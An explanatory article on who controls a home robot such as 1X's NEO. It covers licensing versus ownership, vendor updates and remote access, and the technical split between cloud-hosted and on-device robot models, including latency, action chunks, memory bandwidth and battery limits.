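# Who controls a robot you own: cloud-hosted and on-device intelligence, updates, repair and the state

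## What owning a robot gives you, and what it leaves with others

A home robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and moves around or handles things in a household. Home robots range from disc-shaped vacuum cleaners to humanoids with arms and legs. Many connect to the internet, and the vendor (the company that sells the robot) often keeps running part of it from its own servers after the sale. The buyer owns the robot's body, but the software that moves it, and the servers and accounts behind that software, usually come on separate terms. Those terms determine much of what an owner can decide without asking anyone.

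One example is NEO, a humanoid from the Californian company 1X that is supposed to fold laundry and tidy shelves. It stands 5 feet 6 inches tall and weighs 66 pounds. On October 28, 2025, 1X offered it for $20,000, with priority delivery in 2026, or by subscription for $499 a month (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, *NEO Home Robot*, 2025). 1X (2026) repeated both prices in January. Customers reserved 10,000 robots in five days, according to 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026), though the first units off the production line went to the company's own staff for testing.

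Merritt (2025), in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*, described the subscription as a rental with a six-month commitment. The customer pays until the robot is returned, according to TechRadar's *You can pre-order this charming Neo Home Robot today*. Forty months of fees come to $19,960, almost the $20,000 purchase price, but the subscriber still doesn't own the robot.

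The $20,000 price buys "full ownership", a three-year warranty and premium support, according to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*. But 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) limit the robot to personal, domestic use and forbid the customer from reselling it to any third party. Because the resale ban is in a document about pre-orders, 1X may mainly have wanted to stop speculators from trading places in the queue, but the wording covers the robot as well as the reservation. The fuller Terms of Sale should settle the question, but they appear only at purchase.

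### The layers of a robot

"Buying a robot" covers several transactions at once, because the law and the vendor treat the parts of the machine differently.

| Layer | What it is | In NEO | How the buyer normally gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body | Frame, motors, battery, cameras | Soft-skinned body that motors move through tendons | Sold |
| Onboard computer | The processor inside the robot | A Jetson Thor, made by the chip company Nvidia | Sold with the body |
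| Firmware | Built-in software that starts the robot and runs its motors, sensors and radios | 1X's control software | Licensed, already installed |
| Model weights | The learned numbers that make up an AI model | Redwood, for chores, and a language model for conversation | Licensed, or kept on the vendor's servers |
| Remote service | Whatever the vendor's computers or staff supply over the internet | Software updates and help from a remote operator | Provided as a service |
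| User account | The login that ties a person to a robot | Access to the app that schedules chores | Provided as a service |

The weights are the least familiar of these. A robot like NEO moves using a vision-language-action model, or VLA, a neural network that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into movements. Training the network produces a very large set of numbers, the weights, and anyone with a usable copy can run the model. 1X's *NEO*, the robot's order page, lists Redwood as the model for learning and performing chores, and the company puts a powerful computer inside the robot to do much of the work. Where the model runs doesn't determine whose it is, since a person can own a computer without having permission or any practical way to copy what is stored on it.

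The vendor can also replace the robot's firmware and weights after delivery by sending new versions over the internet (an over-the-air update).

Contracts for other robots divide the machine along similar lines. Bonsai Robotics' *Bonsai Amiga Terms and Conditions of Sale And License Agreement* (2026) is both a sale contract and a licence for the company's Amiga farm robot. LuxAI, which makes a humanoid for teaching and research called QTrobot, separates the goods, the embedded software and the time-limited subscriptions in its *Terms and Conditions of Sale for Professionals*. The definitions of embedded software and subscriptions both include updates, so a buyer can't tell from the definitions alone whether next year's fixes come with the robot.

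Boston Dynamics goes further with Spot, its four-legged robot. Under the *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2020), the company sells only to customers who accept its terms, and it offers automatic scheduling around the weather and AI inspection of camera images as subscriptions. Even a customer who owns the robot needs a separate licence to program it joint by joint. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2023) requires customers who buy that licence to acknowledge that such programming may make Spot behave in unexpected ways.

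### Owning a copy and holding a licence

Someone who buys a printed book owns that copy but no part of the copyright. Owning the copy lets them lend the book, sell it or write in the margins without asking the publisher. A licence is a permission with conditions, and it can end when the customer breaks one.

In *The End of Ownership*, the law professors Perzanowski and Schultz (2016) described the ordinary rights buyers lose when sellers replace ownership with licensing, such as the rights to resell, lend, give away, modify and repair what they bought. They opened with Amazon's remote deletion of copies of Orwell's *1984* that Kindle customers had paid for. They found that a main cause of such insecurity was the store's terms, under which content is "licensed, not sold" and Amazon may revoke access without a refund if the customer breaks any term. They found the same approach spreading to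 physical goods that contain software. In 2014, Keurig released a coffee machine that would not brew rival brands' coffee and displayed a message telling customers to buy Keurig's, although nobody disputed that the customers owned their machines.

One reasonable defence of licensing is that people can pay for exactly the rights they need. Under NEO's monthly plan, for example, a household can try a humanoid for six months for $2,994 instead of spending $20,000 on one it may not want. Perzanowski and Schultz accepted that some such arrangements widen choice, but thought the benefits were often overstated. They worried partly that buyers can't easily tell what rights they are getting. A buyer knows roughly what owning a book means, but every licence is different and some change after the purchase, so reading an e-book's licence reveals almost nothing about a coffee machine's. They also thought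 most consumers know little about how licensing differs from owning. This objection is weak when a rental is openly labelled as one, but strong when a $20,000 purchase includes a licence.

A licence matters more when the vendor can still reach the machine after selling it. Zittrain (2008), in *Tethered Appliances, Software as Service, and Perfect Enforcement*, named such connected products "tethered appliances". They are easy to use and hard to tinker with, and the vendor can easily change them from afar long after the sale. He contrasted them with toasters. A newer toaster might have a third slot, but no company representative comes round to refit the old ones. The vendor of a tethered product can add or remove such a feature overnight. Zittrain concluded that these appliances are "rented instead of owned, even if one pays up front for them".

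Zittrain's main example came from a patent case. A Texas jury found that the satellite-television company EchoStar had infringed patents held by TiVo, a maker of digital video recorders. In August 2006 the court gave EchoStar 30 days to disable recording in all but 192,708 of the millions of infringing units already with customers. Because the units were tethered to EchoStar, the company could comply by loading one update onto a central server instead of going from house to house. When Zittrain wrote, an appeal had put the order on hold and no one had yet switched off a recorder. He expected sceptics to ask why a company would ever make a change its customers did not want, and the case shows that someone else, such as a court, may compel it to.

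The buyer of a NEO keeps its 66-pound body whatever happens to 1X, so "rented" is too strong a word for the hardware. The word comes closer to describing the robot's abilities, since the vendor can alter them or withdraw the service behind them. NEO also depends on its tether to the vendor more than a video recorder did. Jang and colleagues promised early owners a robot that could open doors, fetch things and turn off the lights, and that would gain abilities "with every software update". Much of what the buyer pays for therefore arrives after the robot does, and an owner who cut the connection to keep 1X out would give up those later abilities. Hoofnagle, Kesari and Perzanowski wrote that buyers of tethered products have to ask what continuing service will cost and whether they can switch providers, as people already do when choosing a mobile phone.

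### Who decides what the contract leaves open

Economists have a definition of ownership that suits a machine made of layers. In 1986 Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued that, because no contract can cover everything that might happen, the owner of an asset is whoever gets to decide in the cases the contract leaves out. Economists call this entitlement the residual right of control. Grossman and Hart were writing about companies. One of their cases was the insurance trade, where it matters a great deal whether the agent or the insurer owns the client list when they stop working together.

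If a NEO contract covers warranty repairs and payment but doesn't mention costumes or winter storage, the owner may dress the robot for Halloween or keep it in the garage all winter. She may do anything with the body that the contract doesn't restrict. With software, the vendor commonly reserves every right that the licence doesn't expressly grant, so if the licence doesn't mention copying the weights to a second robot, she probably may not do it. The owner can therefore hold the residual rights over the robot's body while the vendor holds those over its software.

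Grossman and Hart cared about this because people put less effort into an asset when someone else will decide what happens to it later. A family that spends a year teaching a robot how they use their kitchen has the same reason to care who controls what the robot has learned.

In 1997, Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model, the difference comes from information. A boss may overrule a subordinate at any time, but if she knows too little to judge the options, she will mostly approve what the better-informed subordinate proposes, so long as their interests are close enough. If the boss learns what she needs to know with probability E, and the subordinate with probability e, the subordinate effectively decides with probability (1 − E) × e. Suppose a robot's owner may accept or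 refuse each update but can judge only one in ten, while the vendor understands them all. The vendor then effectively decides nine updates in ten, even though the owner has the right to refuse any of them.

A robot's owner can lack real authority even when she knows what she wants. 1X initially blocks its NEO robot from all cooking, the Czech technology site SMARTmania reported in *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*. An owner has every right to decide that her NEO should make an omelette, but the robot will not make one. There may be sound reasons for the block. NEO nearly fell over while closing a dishwasher in an early press trial, and falling with a hot pan would be more dangerous. If 1X lifts the block in a later update, the owner's formal authority will not change, but her real authority over the robot will grow because of 1X's decision.

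### Five powers over a robot

It helps to ask about five separate powers over a robot like this, rather than just who owns it. An owner can check each one at home.

- The power to run the robot is control over whether it works at all. Turn off the home router and the robot's own mobile connection, and see whether it still does yesterday's chores.
- The power to direct it is control over which tasks it does. Ask for a lawful chore that its body could manage but that the vendor's app does not offer, and see whether it tries.
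- The power to change it covers altering its software and also leaving the software alone. Refuse the next update, or go back to the previous version, and see whether the robot keeps working.
- The power to stop it is the power to halt it and keep it halted. Stop the robot in the middle of a task with your phone switched off, and see whether it stays still until someone in the house restarts it.
- The power to keep others out is control over who else can reach in. List everyone who can see through its cameras or move its arms, and check that you can shut out each of them from inside the house.

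Passing the router test is necessary for the first power but may not be enough. Realbotix prices its humanoids at $11,950 for a tabletop model and $59,950 for a full body, with first deliveries due in the second half of 2027. Operating either one requires a subscription to the company's configuration app, which starts at $19.99 a month. An optional upgrade lets the robot process conversation and vision entirely on its own hardware, but the company's announcement includes no exemption from the subscription for those who buy it.

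Two parties can also hold the same power. An owner may be able to stop a robot by unplugging it, while the vendor can stop it from a server. This overlap matters most for the powers to run the robot and to keep others out, because one party can undo what the other has decided.

Different parties can hold the five at the same time. 1X says a NEO owner can pilot the robot from anywhere in the world with a phone and a virtual-reality headset. A company operator can also steer it by appointment. 1X writes the updates and decides when the robot may cook. A court with authority over 1X might order the company to switch off a function, as the Texas court ordered EchoStar to do, and the robot would still belong to its buyer.

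## How robot models divide the work between the robot and remote servers

A robot passes the router test only if every model it needs for the chore runs inside it. Large models need more memory and electrical power than a battery-powered robot can easily spare, so some designs run them on servers. But a robot that waited for a server before every small movement would be slow, and a walking robot would fall over. Designers therefore split the work into layers that run at different speeds, and the slower layers are easier to host on a server.

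### One instruction, step by step

Suppose someone tells a humanoid "put the cup in the sink", and the vendor hosts the planning model. The robot's cameras photograph the kitchen, and its onboard computer uploads the image with the instruction. On the server, an embodied reasoning model (a model that plans a task and passes each step to the VLA) splits the request into steps: walk to the table, pick up the cup, carry it to the sink, let go. The server sends the first step back to the robot as a line of text or a call to a software function.

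The VLA combines the text of the step with new camera images and the current joint angles, and outputs an action chunk, a short run of future movements that the robot can carry out while it waits for the next chunk. Motor controllers turn each movement into electric current, measuring the joints again each time to correct for the weight of the cup or a bump against the table. Meanwhile, a balance controller shifts the legs and torso. Once new images show the cup in the robot's hand, the planning model sends the next step.

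| Layer | Output | Usual rate | Can a remote server do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning model | The next step | About one to nine decisions a second | Yes |
| VLA | A chunk of movements | About three to ten chunks a second | Yes, if each chunk lasts long enough to cover the delay |
| Chunk playback | One target position for each joint | About 20 to 200 targets a second | No |
| Balance and joint control | Motor commands | About 1,000 commands a second | No |

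The planning part of Figure's *Helix*, a 2025 model for the company's humanoids, ran seven to nine times a second, the highest planning rate. Its successor outputs 200 joint targets and 1,000 balance commands a second, according to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*. *Robotic Manipulation is Vision-to-Geometry Mapping* (2026) lists eight vision-language-action models (VLAs) that take about 100 to 330 milliseconds to respond.

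A planning model can control a robot without a VLA, but not very well. In *Gemini Robotics* (2025), Google DeepMind's reasoning model wrote code to control a real two-armed robot. It handed a banana from one arm to the other in 30% of trials and wiped a surface in 44%, but it never folded a dress, mostly because it couldn't place the grippers precisely enough. With ten demonstrations to imitate, it folded the dress in 56% of trials.

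Balance control stays on the robot because it has to issue commands so quickly. A controller that issues 1,000 commands a second has one millisecond for each. *vla.cpp* (2026), which describes a program for running VLAs on different hardware, reports that the fastest round trip between an industrial arm and its model took 111 milliseconds, including the model's computing time, which is long enough for a balance controller to miss 111 commands.

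Gravity also limits how long a robot can wait for a correction to its balance. A standing robot can be treated as a stick balanced on one end, with its weight a metre above the floor. An uncorrected small lean grows by a factor of ½(e^(t/T) + e^(−t/T)) after t seconds, where T is √(height/gravitational acceleration), here about 0.32 seconds. A lean of one degree becomes 1.3 degrees after a quarter of a second and more than 11 degrees after one second. A robot might recover from a quarter-second delay if the delay never got longer, but an internet connection doesn't guarantee that.

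Moving the balance controller off the robot would also bring little benefit because the controller is small. Figure's balance network has ten million parameters, or weights, while the large models that researchers place on servers have billions.

### The delay budget

A robot that gets its action chunks from a server has to wait for each one. The total delay is

L = capture + upload + queue + inference + download

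Capture is the time the camera takes to deliver an image. The queue is the wait for a free processor on the server, and inference is the time the model takes to run.

*Advancing Multi-Robot Networks via MLLM-Driven Sensing, Communication, and Computation* (2026) sets out a time budget of 100 milliseconds per answer for a two-armed robot whose cloud-hosted VLA has to answer ten times a second. The model takes 70 to 80 milliseconds. Passing images between programs takes another 6 to 18 with standard robotics software, or 1.5 to 3 with the camera makers' own software. That leaves between 2 and 28 milliseconds for the trip to the server and back, which a home connection can easily use up. *VLA-ULAP* (Cao, Oi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which sending a single image over Wi-Fi took tens of milliseconds.

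Action chunks loosen this budget. A chunk of H actions, played at f actions per second, lasts H/f seconds. If the robot requests the next chunk as it starts playing the current one, its motion is continuous only when H/f is greater than L.

A chunk of 50 actions played at 50 a second lasts one second. If the server's reply takes 0.25 seconds, the robot gets through 12 or 13 actions before the new chunk arrives and has at least 37 left. If the connection stalls and the reply takes 1.5 seconds, the robot runs out of actions after one second and stops mid-movement for half a second.

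Simpler software doesn't request the next chunk until it has finished the current one. The *vla.cpp* tests show what that costs. The arm picked up a cup and put it in a basket, playing 25 actions at 20 a second and then waiting. The actions took 1.25 seconds, so the effective rate should be about

25 / (L + 1.25) actions a second

Across four combinations of hardware and software, L ranged from 0.11 to 3.65 seconds. The formula predicts 18.4 actions a second at the lowest L and 5.1 at the highest, and the developers measured 17.7 and 5.0. In the slowest case, the arm stood still about three quarters of the time.

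*Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026) describes a way to keep the robot from waiting for the server. One part of the robot's software sends images to the server and collects the replies, while a separate part sends commands to the motors at a fixed rate. A slow reply doesn't delay the next command as long as the robot still has actions left to carry out.

Overlapping the work in this way means that each chunk is slightly out of date when it arrives. If the reply took 0.25 seconds, the first 12 or 13 actions in the new chunk were meant for moments that have already passed. *Toward Real-Time VLAs* estimates the delay and skips those actions, which leaves less of the chunk to cover the wait for the next one. If the robot also sends only one request at a time, a chunk that arrives after a delay of L seconds has already lost L seconds of actions, and its replacement takes another L seconds to arrive.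 The chunk therefore has to last longer than 2L, so a one-second chunk can cover only delays of less than half a second.

A vendor could make the chunks longer to protect the robot against a bad connection, but the robot plays each chunk without checking it against new images, so it would be less able to respond if someone moved the cup. Cao and colleagues tested this with SmolVLA, a small VLA that outputs 50 actions at a time. When a simulated robot played all 50 before calling the model again, instead of only the first 20, the number of calls fell by 53.4%, but the success rate also fell, from 64.9% to 50.3%.

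### Where the models run in current designs

The first Gemini Robotics, from March 2025, split the VLA between a large "backbone" in the cloud and a smaller action decoder on the robot's own computer. For the backbone, Google DeepMind trained a smaller version of its reasoning model, Gemini Robotics-ER, which cut the response time from seconds to under 160 milliseconds. With the decoder added, the VLA took about 250 milliseconds to turn camera images into a chunk of movements. The robot still carried out 50 actions a second because each chunk contained several actions. At that rate, a chunk needs at least 13 actions to cover a quarter of a second.

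The owner of such a robot would have the decoder at home, but it needs input from the backbone. In return for this dependence, the robot may perform better. Google DeepMind compared Gemini Robotics with two other models that ran on a workstation beside the robot, after training all three on the same robot data. Gemini Robotics succeeded more than 80% of the time on half of the 20 tasks, and on some of the hardest it was the only model to succeed at all. This is some evidence that a cloud-hosted model is worth having, but the models also differed in design and in what they had learned before the robot training, so it's unclear how much of the advantage came from the bigger computer.

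Parada (2026) announced Gemini Robotics 2 on July 30 in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*. It uses separate models for planning and movement. The vision-language-action model (VLA) controls a whole humanoid, including its legs and fingers. The reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, talks to people, plans tasks lasting several minutes and checks progress. Parada doesn't say where the main VLA runs. For robots that have to work without a connection, Google offers On-Device 2, which Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* describes as a lightweight version of the VLA. This suggests that the main VLA normally needs a server or at least a much larger computer, but Google could mean only that it is too big for most robots.

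According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), developers use ER 2 over the internet through an application programming interface (a way for one program to use another), under Google's terms of use. The model runs on Google's servers, and developers need no particular hardware. A household might buy a robot from one company and depend on a second company for the robot's planning, without having a contract with the second.

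According to *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026), a developer lists the robot's abilities as tools, such as a vision-language-action (VLA) model or a navigation program, and streams video and sound to the ER 2 model, which calls the tools as needed. The robot can keep moving while ER 2 works out the next step. Google's *Gemini Robotics ER 2 Preview* lists a separate version for streaming because the standard one doesn't support the live connection.

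ER 2's test results show why other models handle movement. Hansen and Xu reported that when it had to find the exact moment of an event in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, it was off by 0.96 seconds on average. That is accurate enough for moving from one step to the next, but closing a gripper on a cup needs much better timing.

Google has since announced Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics and a faster model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey from November 2026, cites both.

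Figure's Helix 02 has three layers. System 2 interprets the scene and the instruction, and passes its result to System 1 as numbers rather than text. System 1 combines those numbers with input from the cameras, touch sensors and joints, and outputs a target for every joint. System 0 handles balance and contact. Figure trained it on more than 1,000 hours of human motion, and it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

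The planning part of the original Helix ran on the robot. Figure doesn't say where Helix 02 runs. In its main demonstration, a robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher over four minutes "entirely from onboard sensors", but data from those sensors could be processed on a remote computer. System 0 must run on the robot, for the reasons above, and System 1 almost certainly does too, because it has only five milliseconds for each target. System 2 could run on the robot or remotely.

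GR00T N1, Nvidia's 2025 model for humanoids, has a similar two-speed design. A vision-language model interprets the scene and plans, and a second model turns the plan into continuous movement. Nvidia has since released GR00T N1.7 to early users, with a commercial licence, and previewed GR00T N2. N2 is a "world action model". Models of this type usually predict both the robot's movements and how the scene will change, so the two-speed description may not fit N2.

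The robot's builder decides where GR00T runs. Nvidia markets Jetson AGX Thor as a computer that can run everything inside the robot, and it lets developers download the weights of GR00T N1.5. Cao and colleagues instead ran N1.7 on a separate graphics card to simulate the cloud. A buyer who sees GR00T on a specification sheet still has to ask the vendor where the model runs.

### Getting by with late or fewer replies

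Two 2026 experiments tested how much of the work a small model on the robot can take over when the large model is far away.

*Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) builds on the fact that some of the information in an image goes out of date faster than the rest. An image from a second ago still shows which cup the instruction refers to and roughly how far the task has got, but not where the gripper is now. A cloud-hosted model with seven billion parameters turns each image into "features", a set of numbers about the task. Without waiting for the server, a small network on the robot combines the latest features it has received, however old, with a current camera image and outputs the actions.

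For training, they took a current image and another from up to 20 steps earlier, and ran both through the large model. They paired each result with the same current image on the robot's side and trained the system to output the same correct action in both cases. Training reduced

(1 − λ) × error with fresh features + λ × error with old features

λ started at zero and rose gradually during training, so that the system learned the task before it had to cope with delay. A detail that is true only at one instant doesn't help reduce the second error, so training pushes the large model towards information that stays useful for longer.

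The team tested the system on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, with delays that varied at random between 1 and 40 steps. At 20 steps a second, the delays averaged about one second and lasted at most two. The system succeeded in 63.8% to 78.0% of trials, depending on the group of tasks, compared with 91.7% to 97.9% without delay. Under the same delays, an earlier method called VLASH, which estimates where the robot will be by the time it acts, succeeded in at most 6.4% of trials, and ordinary VLAs succeeded in at most 3.0%.

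Peng and colleagues also measured where the improvement came from. They gave the large model images that were 20 steps old and recorded how far the actions moved from those produced with fresh images. This change equals the drift in the features multiplied by the rate at which that drift carries over into the actions. It was 0.391 × 1.082, or 0.423, for the ordinary model and 0.160 × 0.295, or 0.047, for the new system. Both factors fell, but the second, which depends on the network on the robot, fell more. With fresh images, the new system was slightly less accurate than the ordinary one.

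They then had a real arm put a toy bear in a box, sometimes moving the target by up to 10 centimetres while the arm was reaching for it. With an extra second of delay, the new system succeeded in eight of ten trials when the target stayed still and in seven of ten when it moved. VLASH failed all twenty. There were too few trials to give precise success rates, but the gap between the two methods is too wide to be luck. A more important limitation for home robots is that the robot side of the system ran on a desktop workstation with a powerful graphics card.

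Cao and colleagues reduced how often the robot has to call the server. In their VLA-ULAP system, the cloud-hosted VLA produces the first chunk, and a model on the robot's side produces some of the later ones. This local model has 7.4 million parameters, roughly one four-hundredth as many as GR00T N1.7. It predicts the next chunk from the current camera images, the joint positions and the actions just carried out, without input from the server. A fixed schedule determines which model produces each chunk. If the local model's share is 75%, three local chunks follow each cloud chunk.

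They tried this with four large models in simulation. The table gives results for the version that averages the predictions of several local models.

| Large model and test | Success with local help | Share of original success kept | Cloud calls removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 on LIBERO | 88.5% | 95.0% | 50.9% |
| VLA-JEPA on LIBERO | 96.3% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| Cosmos-Policy in simulated kitchens with unfamiliar objects | 64.8% | 98.5% | 49.2% |
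| X-VLA on five instructions in a row | 67.6% | 98.0% | 45.3% |

Cao and colleagues chose these results from a range of settings. Doing a larger share of the work on the robot removed more calls, but the robot failed more often, and on the five-instruction test the losses grew as the chain of tasks got longer.

In physical trials, a small arm put a ping-pong ball in a bowl and a glue stick in a cup. The mean number of cloud calls per successful attempt fell from 17.3 to 5.1 for the ball and from 19.0 to 5.3 for the glue stick. With objects in familiar positions, the arm placed the ball in 48 of 50 trials, compared with 41 when GR00T did everything, though some of that gain may be due to chance. With objects in new positions, the two methods did equally well.

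The local model ran on a Mac in these trials. In a separate test on a Jetson Orin Nano, a computer that sells for about $249, it took 21 milliseconds and used 0.12 joules per prediction. GR00T took 289 milliseconds, excluding any network delay, and used 40 joules on a workstation graphics card.

A quick local model can also make a robot better at its task. Cao and colleagues simulated two chores with moving obstacles and kept the scene changing while the large model computed. With the local model taking half the turns, the success rate rose from 77.5% to 88.5% for putting coffee pots on a stove, and from 50.0% to 65.5% for putting a mug in a microwave and closing the door.

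### What still works when a layer is cut off

A robot with an onboard VLA can finish the step it is on if only the planning model is unreachable. It may also follow short commands such as "pick up the cup", if the vendor's software lets the owner send them directly to the VLA. It can't break a long chore into steps or check whether each one succeeded.

A robot that loses its connection may also lose a safety check. Hansen and Xu reported that ER 2 halted a humanoid when someone came near and let it resume once the area was clear. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) recommends using a reasoning model for high-level safety, along with low-level controllers and safety mechanisms specific to the robot. If a vendor relies on a remote model to notice people, it has a good reason to make the robot stop when the connection drops. The owner then can't use the robot offline, even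 if its VLA would still work. A vendor that ran the check on the robot wouldn't need that restriction.

If the VLA runs in the cloud and the connection drops, the robot has only the rest of its last chunk of actions, often a second or less. After that, its software has to do something simple, such as holding the arm still, while the balance controller keeps the robot on its feet. A system like Peng and colleagues' can keep going for longer using old features. But they warn that even the task information can go out of date during a long disconnection, and that a real robot would still need a local fallback.

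Results from Cao and colleagues suggest how well a fallback could work. In one test on LIBERO, GR00T generated only the first chunk and the local model generated the rest. The simulated robot succeeded in 78.2% of trials with one local model and 81.0% with two, compared with 93.2% when GR00T controlled the robot throughout. That is impressive for such a small model, but it had been trained on successful attempts at the same tasks. A home robot with a similar fallback might manage the chores it was trained on and fail at anything new.

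In the router test, a robot that keeps moving for a second after the connection drops may only be playing out its last chunk of actions, and one that finishes the chore may be using instructions it received earlier. A better test is to disconnect the robot first, wait a minute, and then ask for two chores, one familiar and one it has never done.

The onboard action model can also fail while the connection still works. A remote planner could then use only the functions built into the robot. Hansen and Xu demonstrated this kind of control with Boston Dynamics' Spot, which fetched a snack while ER 2 called the robot's built-in functions for walking and moving its arm.

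A remote server cannot replace the robot's motor and balance controllers. If these controllers fail or someone cuts the power, a robot vacuum cleaner stops where it is, but a standing humanoid is likely to fall. To stop a humanoid safely in the middle of a task, its owner needs the balance controller to keep running until the robot has sat down or is resting against something.

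## What can run entirely on the robot

A humanoid's balance controller has to run on the robot, but a vendor can put the VLA and the planning model either on the robot or on a server. A vendor may choose servers because the robot's computer isn't powerful enough, because hosting is cheaper, or because it wants to keep the model secret. A buyer can check the first reason, since the limits of an onboard computer are fairly easy to calculate. The best robot computers on sale in 2026 can run a good VLA and a medium-sized planning model.

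### Memory, bandwidth and battery

A robot's memory limits which models it can run. A model with seven billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes if each parameter is stored in two bytes, and 7 gigabytes if the developer rounds each one to a single byte. The robot needs other programs too. In *Offload or Overload*, Pohland, Foukas and colleagues (2026) found that a set of programs for mapping rooms, planning, avoiding obstacles and handling objects needed about 50 gigabytes, including the operating system. That was too much for the team's 32-gigabyte Jetson AGX Orin, but Jetson Thor, the computer inside NEO, has 128 gigabytes. A robot with less memory could load each model only when it needs it, but each swap would take many seconds.

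Memory bandwidth, the rate at which the processor can read from memory, limits how fast a model can write. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the processor has to read all the weights again. The time per token therefore has a lower bound:

time per token ≥ parameters × bytes per parameter ÷ memory bandwidth

Thor's bandwidth is 273 gigabytes a second, according to NVIDIA's *back to school*, a comparison of the company's robot computers. For a seven-billion-parameter model at one byte per parameter, the bound is

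7 GB ÷ 273 GB/s ≈ 0.026 seconds, or 26 milliseconds

| Robot computer | Memory | Bandwidth | Minimum time per token for this model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin Nano | 8 GB | 102 GB/s | 69 ms |
| Jetson AGX Orin | 64 GB | 204.8 GB/s | 34 ms |
| Jetson AGX Thor | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | 26 ms |

A processor with faster arithmetic would not shorten these times. Storing each parameter in half a byte would halve them but make the model somewhat less accurate. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and only that part counts toward the time.

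At 26 milliseconds a token, a planning model could generate a 40-token instruction in about a second, fast enough to finish while the robot walks to the table. A model ten times as large would still fit in Thor's memory, but would take more than ten seconds to generate the same instruction. That delay is a good technical reason to keep the largest planning models on servers.

The battery is the third limit. Maheshwari (2025), in *Introducing NVIDIA Jetson Thor, the Ultimate Platform for Physical AI*, put Thor's maximum power at 130 watts. Pohland and colleagues estimated the effect of such a computer on Stretch 3, a wheeled robot with a gripper, whose motors and sensors use 30 watts. Its 216-watt-hour battery lasts six hours with a 6-watt computer that only passes data to a server. They estimated that a large onboard computer could drain the battery up to 160% faster, which would reduce its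 life to about 2.3 hours.

*Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (Adamopoulos, Fakhri and colleagues, 2026) cites the same study for a smaller loss, up to about 45% of operating time. An onboard computer drawing about 35 watts would cut Stretch 3's operating time by that much, so the smaller figure could describe a lighter workload.

The loss should be smaller for a humanoid, because its motors use much more power. Nvidia's reference humanoid, a research design that contains a Thor, runs for about three hours on a 0.972-kilowatt-hour battery, according to IT-Online's *Nvidia Isaac GR00T is a reference for academic research* (2026). Its average power use is therefore about 324 watts. If that includes Thor at full power, replacing it with a 6-watt onboard computer and a server would extend the runtime to nearly five hours. If it includes Thor at its lowest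 setting, 40 watts, the robot would gain only about 20 minutes.

Thor is also expensive. The developer kit costs $3,499, according to CNX Software's *$3499 NVIDIA Jetson AGX Thor Developer Kit features 2070 TOPS Jetson T5000* (2025). That is more than a sixth of NEO's price, although a vendor buying in bulk presumably pays less. A version of Thor with 64 gigabytes of memory has the same bandwidth and uses at most 75 watts, so it could run a seven-billion-parameter model with the same 26-millisecond bound.

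### Why action chunks are faster than text

The bound matters most for VLAs that write their movements as text. VLA-0, for example, writes its actions as numbers and needs 208 tokens per call. It has 3.75 billion parameters at two bytes each, so on Thor each token takes at least about 27 milliseconds and each call at least 5.7 seconds. *VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured time of 6.3 seconds.

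Many newer VLAs use a method called flow matching. The model starts with random numbers for a whole chunk of actions and adjusts them all together, usually in five to ten rounds. Each round requires reading the weights of the part of the model that generates movements, but the number of rounds is the same whether the chunk contains 10 actions or 50. Other VLAs produce the entire chunk in one pass.

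Xu and colleagues timed 18 open models on Thor, one of them in two versions, giving each the same camera images and instruction. The fastest, X-VLA, took 77 milliseconds. GR00T N1.7, which generates actions by flow matching, was 53 times faster than VLA-0, which writes them as tokens, although the two models are similar in size. Parameter count explained only 9% of the variation in response time. The clearest comparison was within MolmoAct2, which can use either method with the same weights and took 2.3 times as long with tokens.

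A model has to spend less than 50 milliseconds of computing time per action in the chunk to keep up with a simulator that plays 20 actions a second. This is the same condition as in the delay budget, with computing time replacing the round trip to a server. Ten of the 19 configurations met it before any optional speed-ups.

Better software cut the response time of π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, from 318 to 44 milliseconds, and that of GR00T N1.7 from 119 to 46. The largest gain came from combining many small operations into fewer large ones and storing weights in four bits. But software that does both existed for only these two of the 18 models, and only on Nvidia's computer. The four-bit versions also moved the robot slightly differently. Xu and colleagues timed the models but didn't test them on chores, so it's unclear how much this difference matters.

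These limits are also changing quickly. In March 2026, Pohland and colleagues reported that DreamZero, a world action model, took 19 seconds per prediction on Thor but needed to take less than one. In November, Nvidia presented GR00T 2 Turbo, a small version of a newer world action model, which takes 124 milliseconds on a Thor inside a humanoid. The robot served popcorn in all 48 tests and cleared a table in 93% of attempts, according to Infobae's *Nvidia presentó un modelo de IA que enseña a robots* (2026).

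### The same task on the robot and on a server

When a vendor moves a model from a server to a robot, the model usually runs on a slower processor, and the vendor often makes it smaller. Published tests measure these effects separately.

Pohland and colleagues tested the same model, π0.5, on different computers. They trained it to control a pair of robot arms costing about $300 each. In each attempt, the arms had 70 seconds to pass a roll of tape from one to the other and put it in a box. The team ran 20 attempts on each computer.

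| Where π0.5 ran | Time to generate a chunk | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre processor (A100) | 60 ms | 80% |
| Jetson Thor | 144 ms | 80% |
| Jetson AGX Orin | 440 ms | 30% |

On the Orin, the arms ran out of actions before the next chunk was ready, moved jerkily and often fumbled the tape. The data-centre processor was more than twice as fast as Thor but didn't improve the success rate, even with a network round trip of less than 15 milliseconds.

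An ordinary home connection would probably do worse. The arms' three cameras sent about 100 megabits of uncompressed video a second, more than many households can upload. Compressing the video to 12 or 6.5 megabits a second lowered the success rate.

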